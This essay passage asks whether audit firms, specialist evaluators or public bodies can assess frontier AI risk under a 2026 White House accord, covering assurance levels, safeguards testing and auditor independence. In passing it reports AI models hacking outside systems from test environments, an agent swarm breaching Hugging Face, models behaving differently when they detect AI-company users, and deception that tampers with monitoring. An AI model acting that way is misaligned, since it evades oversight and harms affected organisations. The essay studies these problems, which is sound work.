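# Whether the professional audit industry can build competence to assess frontier AI risk

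## Auditors, evaluators and what AI companies have agreed to

An AI safety audit is an outside examination of whether an AI company's models and safeguards match the company's claims about them. The idea comes from accounting, where independent firms have checked companies' financial statements for well over a century. Accounting firms and a newer group of security assessors later began selling reports on how companies protect their computer systems and customer data, and both now sell similar reports about AI. A few research organisations, most of them small and young, test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, and some have also begun to review developers' safety claims.

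Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Nobody has settled who counts as one, so either group could end up with the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complained that the companies' agreement with the White House doesn't specify who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai heads Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, and so has a commercial reason to want entry requirements that Schellman already meets. The complaint still looks fair, because a developer could hire an accounting firm, a security assessor or a team of machine-learning researchers and plausibly say that it had kept its promise.

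If an accounting or security firm is chosen, people trained on financial and security controls will have to judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was sound and whether a safeguard would withstand someone trying to defeat it. They will also have to report any bad news to the company that pays their fee.

### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House's later list has SpaceX in place of xAI. The accord is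 two pages long, including a page of signatures.

The remaining page describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up. In Mascellino's paraphrase they are:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. The risks include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies should also ensure that their models do not hack into technical systems.
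2. An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, and whether the company fixes the problems they turn up.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

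The point about hacking follows recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. The rest of the design is close to how listed companies police their accounts. Management runs the controls, internal audit checks them, an outside firm gives its opinion and a board committee hears from all three. That resemblance helps to explain why accounting firms took an interest early. EY, one of the four largest, published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), a guide for directors, within six weeks of the signing.

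The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text does allow that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices. Zuckerberg called the accord a start, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

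The September text had no dates. Those came from the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force began with a 120-day deadline and an instruction to the laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who earlier ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees how listed companies in the United States report and audit their accounts. The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House published the dates that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set them out as follows.

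| What each company undertook | Due by |
| --- | --- |
| Set up a team of its own to monitor the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for technical controls on safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

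These too are voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the original report of the deadlines, by the news site Semafor, which describes the accord as nonbinding. A company can meet its deadline by signing an engagement letter as late as December 31, and, as Stan pointed out, auditors have no date by which they must finish anything.

Oddly, the auditor starts a month before the minimum standards are due, so a firm that accepts the work in December agrees to examine controls before the client has decided what they must achieve. The board committee is also supposed to meet by the end of January. An auditor who started on the last day of December would have had four or five weeks by then, and I would be surprised if the committee had much more than a plan of work to review at its first meeting.

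The wording also changed between the September accord, which allowed for an "auditor or evaluator", and the December commitment, which specifies an auditor. According to the White House statement, as reported in the Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Read literally, this gives the auditor a monitoring role. Under the accord, the company does the monitoring and the outsider assesses whether it works. The difference matters to an accountant because someone who helps run a control is badly placed to give an independent opinion on it. Stan's table assigns monitoring to the internal team alone, which is probably what the drafters meant.

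### The parts of an assurance engagement

Accountants call this kind of work assurance. An independent practitioner gathers evidence and concludes whether a claim or a system meets stated criteria. Policy Authority's *Third-Party Assurance Report*, a glossary entry, defines it in much the same way and ties the result's value to the independence and objectivity of whoever produces it. When the subject is something other than financial statements, US accountants do most of this work as "attestation engagements", under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

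Every engagement has the same few parts. The table compares a routine case (a report on security at a cloud storage company) with the audit that the accord describes.

| Part | Cloud company's security report | AI audit under the accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible party, who answers for the subject | The cloud company's management | The developer's management |
| Practitioner, who examines it | A licensed accounting firm | An external auditor or evaluator |
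| Users, who rely on the result | Business customers | The board committee |
| Subject | Controls over who can open customers' files | Controls over what models can do and how they behave |
| Criteria, the yardstick | The AICPA's published criteria | Probably the companies' own minimum standards |
| Evidence | Access logs, approval records, interviews | Unsettled |
| Conclusion | An opinion on whether the controls met the criteria | An assessment of whether the controls are working |

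The right-hand column gets weaker towards the bottom, but the users are already a problem. Zuckerberg said the accord was meant to give the American people and the companies' customers confidence that the technology works as intended, but the reports go to a committee of each company's own board. A director can call the auditor in and ask what a sentence means or what the auditor left out, while a customer has no such access and may never see the report.

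*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), which deals with the accord's second layer rather than its third, sorts the risks an audit team might cover into three levels. The model level covers dangerous capabilities, the validity of the tests for them, and the systems that make a model refuse harmful requests. The system level covers access controls, logging, incident response and protection of the model's weights, the files of numbers someone would need to steal to copy the model. The governance level covers board oversight, safety committees and the checks a model must pass before release. An experienced security assessor would be familiar with most of the system level and much of the governance level, while the doubts about competence mostly concern the model level.

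*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that audits should cover the whole organisation, including how a company uses its models internally and makes decisions about safety, because an audit of one released product would miss both.

Criteria distinguish an audit from an expert's opinion. Assurance standards require them to be suitable, which includes being relevant, complete, neutral and clear enough for two competent practitioners to reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. The AICPA wrote its security criteria for use across thousands of companies. For frontier models, the accord's closest equivalent is a set of minimum standards that the companies will write for themselves. Companies can also choose their own criteria in ordinary assurance work, so this does not rule out an engagement, but the conclusion is then only as demanding as the criteria.

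Desai wants assessors to have enough evidence and the freedom to report unfavourable findings. A company can easily hand over a record of who approved a release, but running fresh tests on an unreleased model takes deeper access, computing time and people who know how to draw out what the model can do.

### Levels of assurance, reports and certificates

Assurance standards recognise two levels of assurance, which differ in how much work the practitioner does. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to a low level, then states the conclusion positively, for example, that in their opinion the controls operated effectively. Limited assurance involves less work, often mainly questioning staff and analysing the company's own figures, and the conclusion is stated negatively, for example, that nothing came to the practitioner's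 attention to suggest the controls had failed. US accountants call the first an examination and the second a review, and neither is a guarantee. In a cheaper service called agreed-upon procedures, the accountant carries out steps settled with the client and reports the findings without offering a conclusion.

A hurried reader could mistake any of these for an auditor's approval. Desai worries that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. That worry applies here because an examination lasting months and a short review would both produce a document with an outside firm's name on it.

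*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a separate scale for this field, the AI Assurance Levels, to standardise which conclusions different audits can support. It recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also lists conditions that must be met for such audits to spread. Two of them, credible oversight of the auditors and rapid growth in the number of people able to do the work, bear on the accord's timetable.

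The form of the result also varies. An accountant's report typically describes the system, the criteria, the tests and any failures the tests found, along with the opinion. The best-known example is the SOC 2 report on a service company's security. A reader might learn from such a report that the opinion was favourable but that four of forty sampled approvals were missing. A certificate is much shorter. A certification body audits an organisation against a standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for the management of AI, and if the organisation passes, the body issues a document naming the standard, the scope and the period of validity. The certification body may itself be accredited, which means that a separate authority has recognised it as competent and impartial. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI. It does not certify that a particular model is safe, although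 marketing could obscure the distinction.

A narrow scope can mislead customers in either form. Desai describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow brief, tests what it covers and issues a favourable report. Customers then take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

### The firms that could take the work

The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) are the largest accounting networks. They have large staffs and long experience in work that requires telling big clients unwelcome things, though their record of doing so is mixed.

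Certification and security assessors are smaller and more specialised. Schellman, for example, assesses cybersecurity and privacy and sells accredited AI assurance. These firms already know how technology companies work internally, though mostly from assessing their security controls.

Specialist evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, mainly test frontier models and review developers' safety claims. Their staff can design a test for a dangerous capability and tell when a score understates what the model can do. But these organisations are less subject than accountants to controls such as professional licensing and outside inspection of their files.

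Desai assigns model behaviour, emerging capabilities and attack scenarios to technical evaluators, and governance, internal controls and supporting evidence to the assurance profession. Desai, who heads an assurance firm, also concedes that neither background automatically qualifies anyone to assess a whole AI system.

### Compliance and adequacy

An auditor would look at a developer's model evaluations, safeguards and safety framework. Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It runs a model evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do, by giving the model a set of laboratory problems and comparing the answers with those of trained virologists. The developer also builds a safeguard, a filter that blocks requests for help with dangerous pathogens. The locks and access rules that keep thieves away from the model's weights are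 safeguards too. Finally, the developer publishes a safety framework, a policy under which it will not release the model if it matches the virologists on more than half of the problems, until the filter is running and a named executive has signed off.

Real frameworks are longer but have the same structure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, describes them as protocols for evaluating models for severe risks and for reducing those risks through information security, deployment safeguards and accountability practices. Companies began to publish them voluntarily in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. When METR counted, twelve had done so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the point of view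 of a hypothetical developer, has headings for the effectiveness of safeguards, the qualifications of evaluation teams and the use of independent external assessors.

An auditor could now carry out two different kinds of review of the invented developer. One is a compliance review, which checks whether the company did what its framework says. The auditor would check whether the company ran the virology test before release, whether the score crossed the threshold, whether the filter was switched on, and whether the executive signed before the launch. An auditor can answer nearly all of these questions from documents, logs and interviews, and an accountant with no background in biology could learn to do so fairly quickly.

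An adequacy review assesses whether the framework and its measures are good enough to contain the risk. The auditor has to judge whether the laboratory problems resemble the steps that stop amateurs, whether half is a sensible threshold, whether the testers tried hard enough to get the model's best performance, and how long the filter would withstand a patient attacker. The developer could pass the first review with no exceptions and fail this one badly if its filter ran every day as described but a determined amateur could get around it in an afternoon.

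The boundary is less clear in practice. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by frontier developers, distinguishes confirmatory assessments from robustness assessments. In a confirmatory assessment, an outsider examines how the developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions, perhaps by repeating some of the tests. This goes beyond checking compliance, because a company can follow its procedure and still draw a conclusion the results do not support. In a robustness assessment, the outsider tests the safety claim independently, using different methods. Robustness assessments would provide most of the evidence an adequacy review needs about a safeguard, but reviewers would also have to judge the thresholds and the framework itself.

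Under the accord, the external auditor must assess whether the controls are "working", which covers both reviews. The narrower review checks that a filter is switched on and processing requests, while the wider one checks that it stops the people it is meant to stop, which is what matters to anyone outside the company. A developer can commission the narrower review from any competent controls auditor by the end of December, but the wider one requires an auditor who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

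## The case that audit firms can build the competence

Most of the people who think accountants could learn to assess frontier AI risk are accountants or work for them. The AICPA, whose members would sell the work, made the case in *A new frontier*, a Journal of Accountancy article by one of its staff writers. EY also stands to gain. Its announcement of a policy paper on the subject, carried by CPA Practice Advisor as *EY and ACCA Share New Guidance on AI Assessments*, described growing demand for services "that align with EY's existing capabilities".

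The case also has fewer independent supporters than it seems to. According to *The Trust Problem with AI* (2026), Cathy Cobey wrote the AI series that the AICPA (2025) publishes with its Canadian counterpart, CPA Canada. Cobey also co-wrote EY's policy paper, as the firm's global responsible AI leader for assurance. Richard Jackson, who leads on AI in EY's assurance business, co-wrote that paper too, supplied much of the Journal's article, and helped write a third piece two days after the White House accord. That piece, *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* (Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues, 2026), argued that trust "must now be proven", with independent assurance as one of the means.

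Nearly all of this material concerns ordinary business AI. KPMG's *What does it mean to “assure AI” in finance?* (2026) typically argues that future auditors will have to give assurance over AI systems that help produce financial information, as well as over reported numbers. KPMG sells audits to the finance departments it is addressing. Anyone who uses this material to argue that audit firms can learn to assess dangerous capabilities is arguing by analogy.

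### Gathering and testing evidence

Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University's Stern School of Business, proposed in the Journal's article that "AI auditors" could give companies an independent check on the software they rely on. Seamans's example is a large company that would want to know that its résumé-sorting software doesn't systematically favour or reject members of protected groups.

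An accountant could already do much of this work. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the hiring software puts forward 60 of the men and 30 of the women, selection rates of 30% and 15%. The auditor confirms that the list of applicants is complete, traces a sample of decisions back to the original applications, repeats the count and reports the gap. *AI assessments*, a policy paper by EY and the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), explains that New York City already requires an independent bias audit of this kind for automated hiring tools.

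Carrie Kostelec, who works on AI assurance at the AICPA, says accountants can cover many subjects because "the common denominator is the rigor and relevance of the assurance process itself". Lee White, who heads the International Federation of Accountants, wrote in a foreword to EY's paper that accountants are "already equipped" to evaluate systems and interpret data. Accountants' standards reflect the same belief, since practitioners outside the United States use one general standard, ISAE 3000, for sustainability reports, internal controls and regulatory compliance.

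Some of this would carry over to auditing a frontier developer. An auditor could check that the company released the same model it tested, included unfavorable runs, and calculated the score as planned. A researcher absorbed in designing a test might skip these dull checks, but any of the errors they would catch can make a well-designed test worthless.

Auditors can assess a system only after somebody has decided what good evidence looks like. In the hiring case, a law requires the auditor to calculate a rate. In other cases, Seamans sees a gap and asks, "What's the definition against which we're testing things?" The AICPA and CPA Canada admit in a joint report that AI assurance lacks suitable criteria, without which readers can interpret a conclusion in different ways, according to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*. They also warn that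 evidence may stop being relevant as a system changes.

A fairly cheap trial could show whether auditors' general skill with evidence carries over to AI evaluations. The trial would give experienced auditors a set of real evaluation reports, some with planted flaws, such as testers who stopped before they had found out what the model could do. If the auditors follow their procedures correctly and still pass the flawed reports, their general skill is not enough.

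### Hiring and training technical staff

Accounting firms have filled a gap in expertise like this before. When clients moved their books onto computers, the firms recruited people who understood computers and had them work alongside the financial auditors. The firms later began selling reports on security controls. Jackson wants the same arrangement for AI, with an auditor and an IT professional assessing the risks together, and calls it a "two-in-the-box mentality".

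Professional rules require an audit team to have the necessary expertise collectively, so no single member needs all of it. The Journal of Accountancy lists the expertise needed for AI as an understanding of computer code, data security, and how to test and monitor a system after launch. In a joint report, the AICPA and CPA Canada accept that a team led by accountants may need to bring in data scientists or AI engineers.

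Firms can move quickly when a market appears. Sensiba, a smaller audit firm promoting its own AI practice, says the first US accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certification came in September 2024 and its own came the following May. The AICPA is organising too. On 2 December 2026, it and CIMA, its partner body for management accountants, announced that Amy Pawlicki would lead "AI alignment and coordination" (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA and CIMA Advance Trust in AI with Appointment of Amy Pawlicki*). "Alignment" here presumably means getting the organisation's AI work to fit together, rather than getting models to behave as intended.

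The comparison with computing depends on firms being able to hire the right people. Database and network specialists were fairly common, and a bank's systems changed slowly enough for a training course to stay useful. Far fewer people have designed a test for dangerous capabilities or broken a serious safeguard, and frontier developers are competing to hire them. EY and its co-authors list the need for qualified professionals among the obstacles to good AI assessments, and ask governments to help build capacity, including through accredited training courses.

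Kostelec expects engagements about how an AI system functions to take place mostly at the companies that develop it, while companies that only use AI are more likely to want a review of their governance. If so, frontier developers will need the kind of work that most accountants have the least experience with.

On the other hand, there are only six developers to audit, so the industry doesn't need many specialists. A firm with one excellent team of 20 could serve one or two clients properly, and a Big Four firm could certainly afford the salaries. The argument fails if the firms make serious offers and still cannot recruit or keep such people. It also fails if the firms hire these specialists as advisers to a partner who signs the opinion and can overrule them, but cannot follow the technical dispute. A developer choosing an auditor in December could learn a lot by asking who would be on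 the team, what evaluations they had built and who would make the final decision.

### Scale, confidentiality and quality control

Large audit firms can spend more than small research organisations. EY is putting more than $1 billion into its next assurance technology platform, according to NACD's speaker profile *Richard Jackson*. Large firms can also put a big team on site at short notice, and their lawyers know how to negotiate access. The firms are used to holding price-sensitive information about companies that compete with each other. This experience matters because a frontier auditor might see an unreleased model, a list of unpatched security flaws and a rival's plans in the same month.

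Audit firms also employ people to review other people's audits. National Law Review's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* quotes a claim that the profession has "well-established processes, professional standards and tools to ensure quality". There are some recent signs of better quality in the firms' main business. The Journal of Accountancy reported that US inspectors found significantly fewer cases in 2025 than in 2024 of auditors failing to gather enough evidence for an opinion on a company's accounts.

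An audit firm's size matters much less for the accord than for the wider market. KPMG found in its own survey that 93% of US companies expect to be deploying or expanding AI in their finance functions within 18 months. Checking all of that would take a large workforce, but the accord covers only six companies. Confidentiality is a better argument for audit firms, though it would lose most of its force if small evaluators could test inside the developer's own systems without sensitive information leaving them. A serious leak from an audit firm would also weaken the argument.

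Quality review can catch only the mistakes that the reviewer understands. A second partner who would notice a missing approval may well approve a file in which the testers made only a feeble attempt to defeat a safeguard. The inspection results provide little evidence on whether reviewers would catch such a failure, because the inspectors were checking financial audits, a subject that they and the firms have known for decades.

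### Professional duties and legal liability

The Journal's article concedes that accountants aren't the only people who could audit AI, but says they differ in that they work under standards of objectivity and independence and can lose their licences. The AICPA and CPA Canada draw a sharper contrast, saying that technology consultancies and internal audit teams also sell or produce what they call AI assurance but may not follow the same professional standards.

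Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, which sells software to auditors, told the Journal that "assurance" is a regulated term in many cases, and that Caseware calls its own document an "evaluation report" for that reason. An accountant who signs an assurance opinion risks discipline from a licensing body and, in some circumstances, a lawsuit from people who relied on it, whereas a research organisation that gets an evaluation wrong mostly risks its reputation. Corporate Board Member's *Building Trust In AI* draws on this accountability when it calls the auditors of listed companies "trusted gatekeepers" who can bridge the gap in public trust.

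Patrick Sullivan, vice president of strategy at A-LIGN, which sells security audits, argues that the profession has a self-interested reason to want rules. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), he says a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

Penalties make people careful only if someone is likely to discover the mistake. When a company collapses after a clean audit, investors have measurable losses and a signed opinion to use as evidence in court. A weak safeguard on a frontier model might go unattacked for years, or contribute to harm that nobody can trace to it. Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the client's own board, so few outsiders could claim to have relied on the opinion. The damage from a severe failure could also exceed anything an accounting firm could pay. The case for liability would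 fail if firms could issue careless AI opinions for years without losing a licence or a lawsuit.

The profession's commercial ambitions also conflict with its duties. Cobey has said that accountants are "perfectly positioned to design and operate" limits on AI agents and real-time monitoring of them. Even if they are, a firm that took on that work should not then audit it. No other firms have the resources of the Big Four, and any of the four that advises a developer on its controls may be ineligible to audit that developer.

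### Desai on independence and expertise

Desai, in the Fortune article on the accord's missing entry requirements, makes the argument that applies most directly to frontier developers: AI developers now need the discipline that the assurance profession has already built, and inventing it again would be wasteful. Desai says the profession has learned that an opinion is only as credible as the people and evidence behind it, and has spent decades working out standards for competence, independence and quality oversight in financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy.

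Desai thinks the real test comes when an assessor finds something the client would rather not hear. An evaluator may discover a serious cybersecurity vulnerability in a frontier model, and the developer may dispute the finding or try to narrow the scope. The evaluator has to stand by the evidence and describe the risk clearly, because the developer needs an accurate account to make decisions about repairs or a delayed release. Desai would have assessors disclose their commercial relationships before they start, work to defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. If a firm helped design the controls it is assessing, its objectivity "deserves scrutiny".

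All of this is sensible, but most of it concerns how an assessor should behave after finding the vulnerability. Someone has to find it first, and Desai has already conceded that neither technical nor assurance experience alone qualifies anyone for the whole task. The profession's standards are therefore a reason to include accountants in the work, but not to put them in charge of all of it.

Desai's example of progress is a joint offering from the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf). The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests that the assessors repeat every quarter. The AICPA is still piloting it and expects a full launch in early 2027, after the accord's deadline for appointing auditors.

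### Using AI to close the gap

Accountants who lack the expertise to assess frontier AI might be able to get it from AI itself. The Journal of Accountancy has featured an accountant who used AI to solve a 40-year-old mathematics problem, and who now sees a "golden opportunity" for the profession in assurance. If AI can help an accountant do that, it could perhaps also help auditors understand how a capability test works, search a developer's logs for signs of trouble and suggest attacks that the company's own testers missed.

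Vendors already sell tools for parts of this work. Fieldguide (2026), which supplies AI agents to audit firms, announced in May that its platform supports audits under AIUC's standard and that its own agents had been certified under it. Such tools should help a good deal with evidence that auditors already understand, such as approval records, because software can read every record where a human team would sample 40.

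AI tools help much less with judgement. Mathematics is unusually safe for non-experts using AI, because software can check a formal proof line by line. No equivalent program can confirm that testers tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. If an AI tool reports that they did, an accountant who lacks the expertise to check has to trust it. Researchers have had poor results so far when using AI models to judge safety research.

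The AICPA has similarly warned its members that AI can distort both the evidence and the auditor's judgement in ordinary financial audits unless firms strengthen their controls, supervision and scepticism (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). That supervision requires someone who could spot a bad answer on their own.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make the strongest models, so an auditor who wanted the best tool might end up examining a developer with that developer's own product. Using a competitor's model would avoid the conflict but put one company's secrets into another company's system. An open model running on the audit firm's own computers would solve both problems, though it would be less capable. Accountants using it would still have to catch flawed evaluations about as often as specialists do before anyone could conclude that the tools make up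 for their lack of expertise.

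## The case for specialist evaluators, public bodies or joint teams

A frontier model's answers can depend on who seems to be asking, whereas the entries in a ledger stay the same whoever reads them. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at more length. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the behaviour harder to spot.

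An auditor who had never run such an experiment would have little reason to doubt clean test results. Specialists know to look for the problem, although nobody in the field yet knows how to solve it.

### Audits led by specialists

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors make the fullest case for audits built around technical expertise. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could expect to win some of the auditing work. The case for specialists, like the case for accountants, therefore has supporters who stand to gain from it.

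The paper defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both must be based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". This excludes most outside testing before 2026, because most testers had only an ordinary user's access. Brundage et al. count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four levels.

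They want audits of whole companies because an auditor can assess one part correctly and still misjudge the danger, which they call an abstraction error. For example, the company might loosen a model's misuse filter or give the model a new tool after the auditor has tested it. Or a model might refuse a harmful request in a single chat but help when other software feeds it the job in stages. Someone who builds and tests these systems will think of such cases sooner than someone who checks approval records. But specialists have a blind spot too. Most existing assessments focus on models and barely cover how the company makes decisions, which an experienced controls auditor would examine first.

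### The four AI Assurance Levels

The paper's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade an audit by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, the auditor has "black-box" access and can only send the model prompts and read its responses. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and "white-box" access gives a full view.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What the audit could catch | What it could miss |
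| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; written statements from the company; a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and computing use; interviews across departments | Sloppy practice; favourable results picked out of a larger set | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
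| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to every model; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; several independently chosen audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

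The costs are loose estimates, and the paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to them.

Auditors can draw only modest conclusions at the lower levels. A typical AAL-1 finding would be that three weeks of black-box testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could report having repeated some of the company's own tests, got the same results and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Auditors begin to address the possibility that the company is lying to them only at AAL-3. The paper acknowledges that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under the standards of some other fields.

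In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and AAL-2 as likely to be achievable by the middle of the year, if companies invested in protecting their secrets during audits. It gave early 2027 as a possible date for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4, both with heavy caveats. An auditor working to the accord's timetable could therefore offer the board committee no more than AAL-1 by the end of January.

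The staffing also changes with the audit level. One evaluation organisation can carry out an AAL-1 audit. AAL-2 requires an accredited organisation, perhaps with subcontractors in fields such as biosafety, and AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors and an oversight body that can inspect their work. AAL-4 probably requires government involvement, according to the paper. The full proposal therefore includes joint teams and a role for the state, and relies on specialists alone only at the lowest level.

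### Finding enough qualified people

*Frontier AI Auditing* would require auditors to have at least deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. Few organisations have all of that. The paper would let a lead auditor hire others to fill the gaps, provided the lead takes responsibility for the scope, the evidence and the conclusions. Its list of possible providers includes accounting firms, law firms and security testers.

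To increase the supply of auditors, the paper proposes an accreditation programme with a basic tier covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics and further endorsements for specialties. People without accreditation could still do technical analysis in a limited role and learn on the job. The paper particularly favours recruiting graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the income.

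Conflicts of interest and the risk of lawsuits are obstacles that training can't remove. Many experts own shares in frontier companies, and barring all of them could leave too few auditors. The paper proposes barring lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and requiring everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. A small evaluator might also turn down the riskiest systems because a single lawsuit could ruin it, so the paper suggests legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice. The accountants, however, claim that liability keeps them careful. Legal protection would bring more specialists into the field but remove some of the pressure that is supposed to make audits reliable.

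The main objection to relying on specialists is that they have little capacity, and METR's largest recent job illustrates this. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how a small METR team investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long or close to it, and some 1.2 million fragments of files. The team used AI for much of the reading and had to ask OpenAI several times to raise its usage limit, which went from 40 million to 400 million tokens (pieces of text) a minute. The team used about $400,000 of computing credits, within the cost range that *Frontier AI Auditing* had estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit.

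Hall and Thompson call the resulting report remarkably thorough, so a few good people can do a lot. But the investigators were examining one incident at one company, whereas six developers will each need an auditor at about the same time. The investigators also finished with doubts about whether their AI had told them the truth.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs experts to match every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. By that standard, a handful of researchers would be too few, even with a large computing budget. Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. Money looks like the smaller problem, since six AAL-1 audits at the top of the estimated range would cost $3.6 million, a trivial sum for frontier AI companies.

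In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described his own organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), as an action-oriented think tank that would run pilot audits but wasn't trying to be the auditor.

Some critics doubt that expanding specialist evaluators would be enough. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Hiring would help with the staff shortage but could make METR less independent, since the obvious recruits come from the same social circle.

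Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have also attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long supported AI safety work. A developer that wants the administration's goodwill may therefore be more comfortable with a Big Four firm, regardless of which team would do better work.

Small evaluators can protect a developer's secrets better than they could a year ago. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer system whose contents are hidden from outsiders. Both parties approved the code before the encrypted questions and model weights went into the enclave, and only AVERI decrypted and graded its run. Google didn't see the questions, and AVERI didn't see the weights.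 This weakens the argument that only large firms can be trusted with a developer's secrets, at least for testing. Flash-Lite is a small model, though, and an enclave can't protect what an auditor learns from interviews or board minutes.

### When the state does the auditing

Governments sometimes inspect dangerous products themselves instead of leaving the inspection to someone the manufacturer hires. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes to see when public bodies do the auditing. Eight are American and cover civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities products, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the European regime for large online platforms.

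The study divides an audit into developing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all of these. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks only the auditors. Stein and colleagues explain the difference with a three-step logic:

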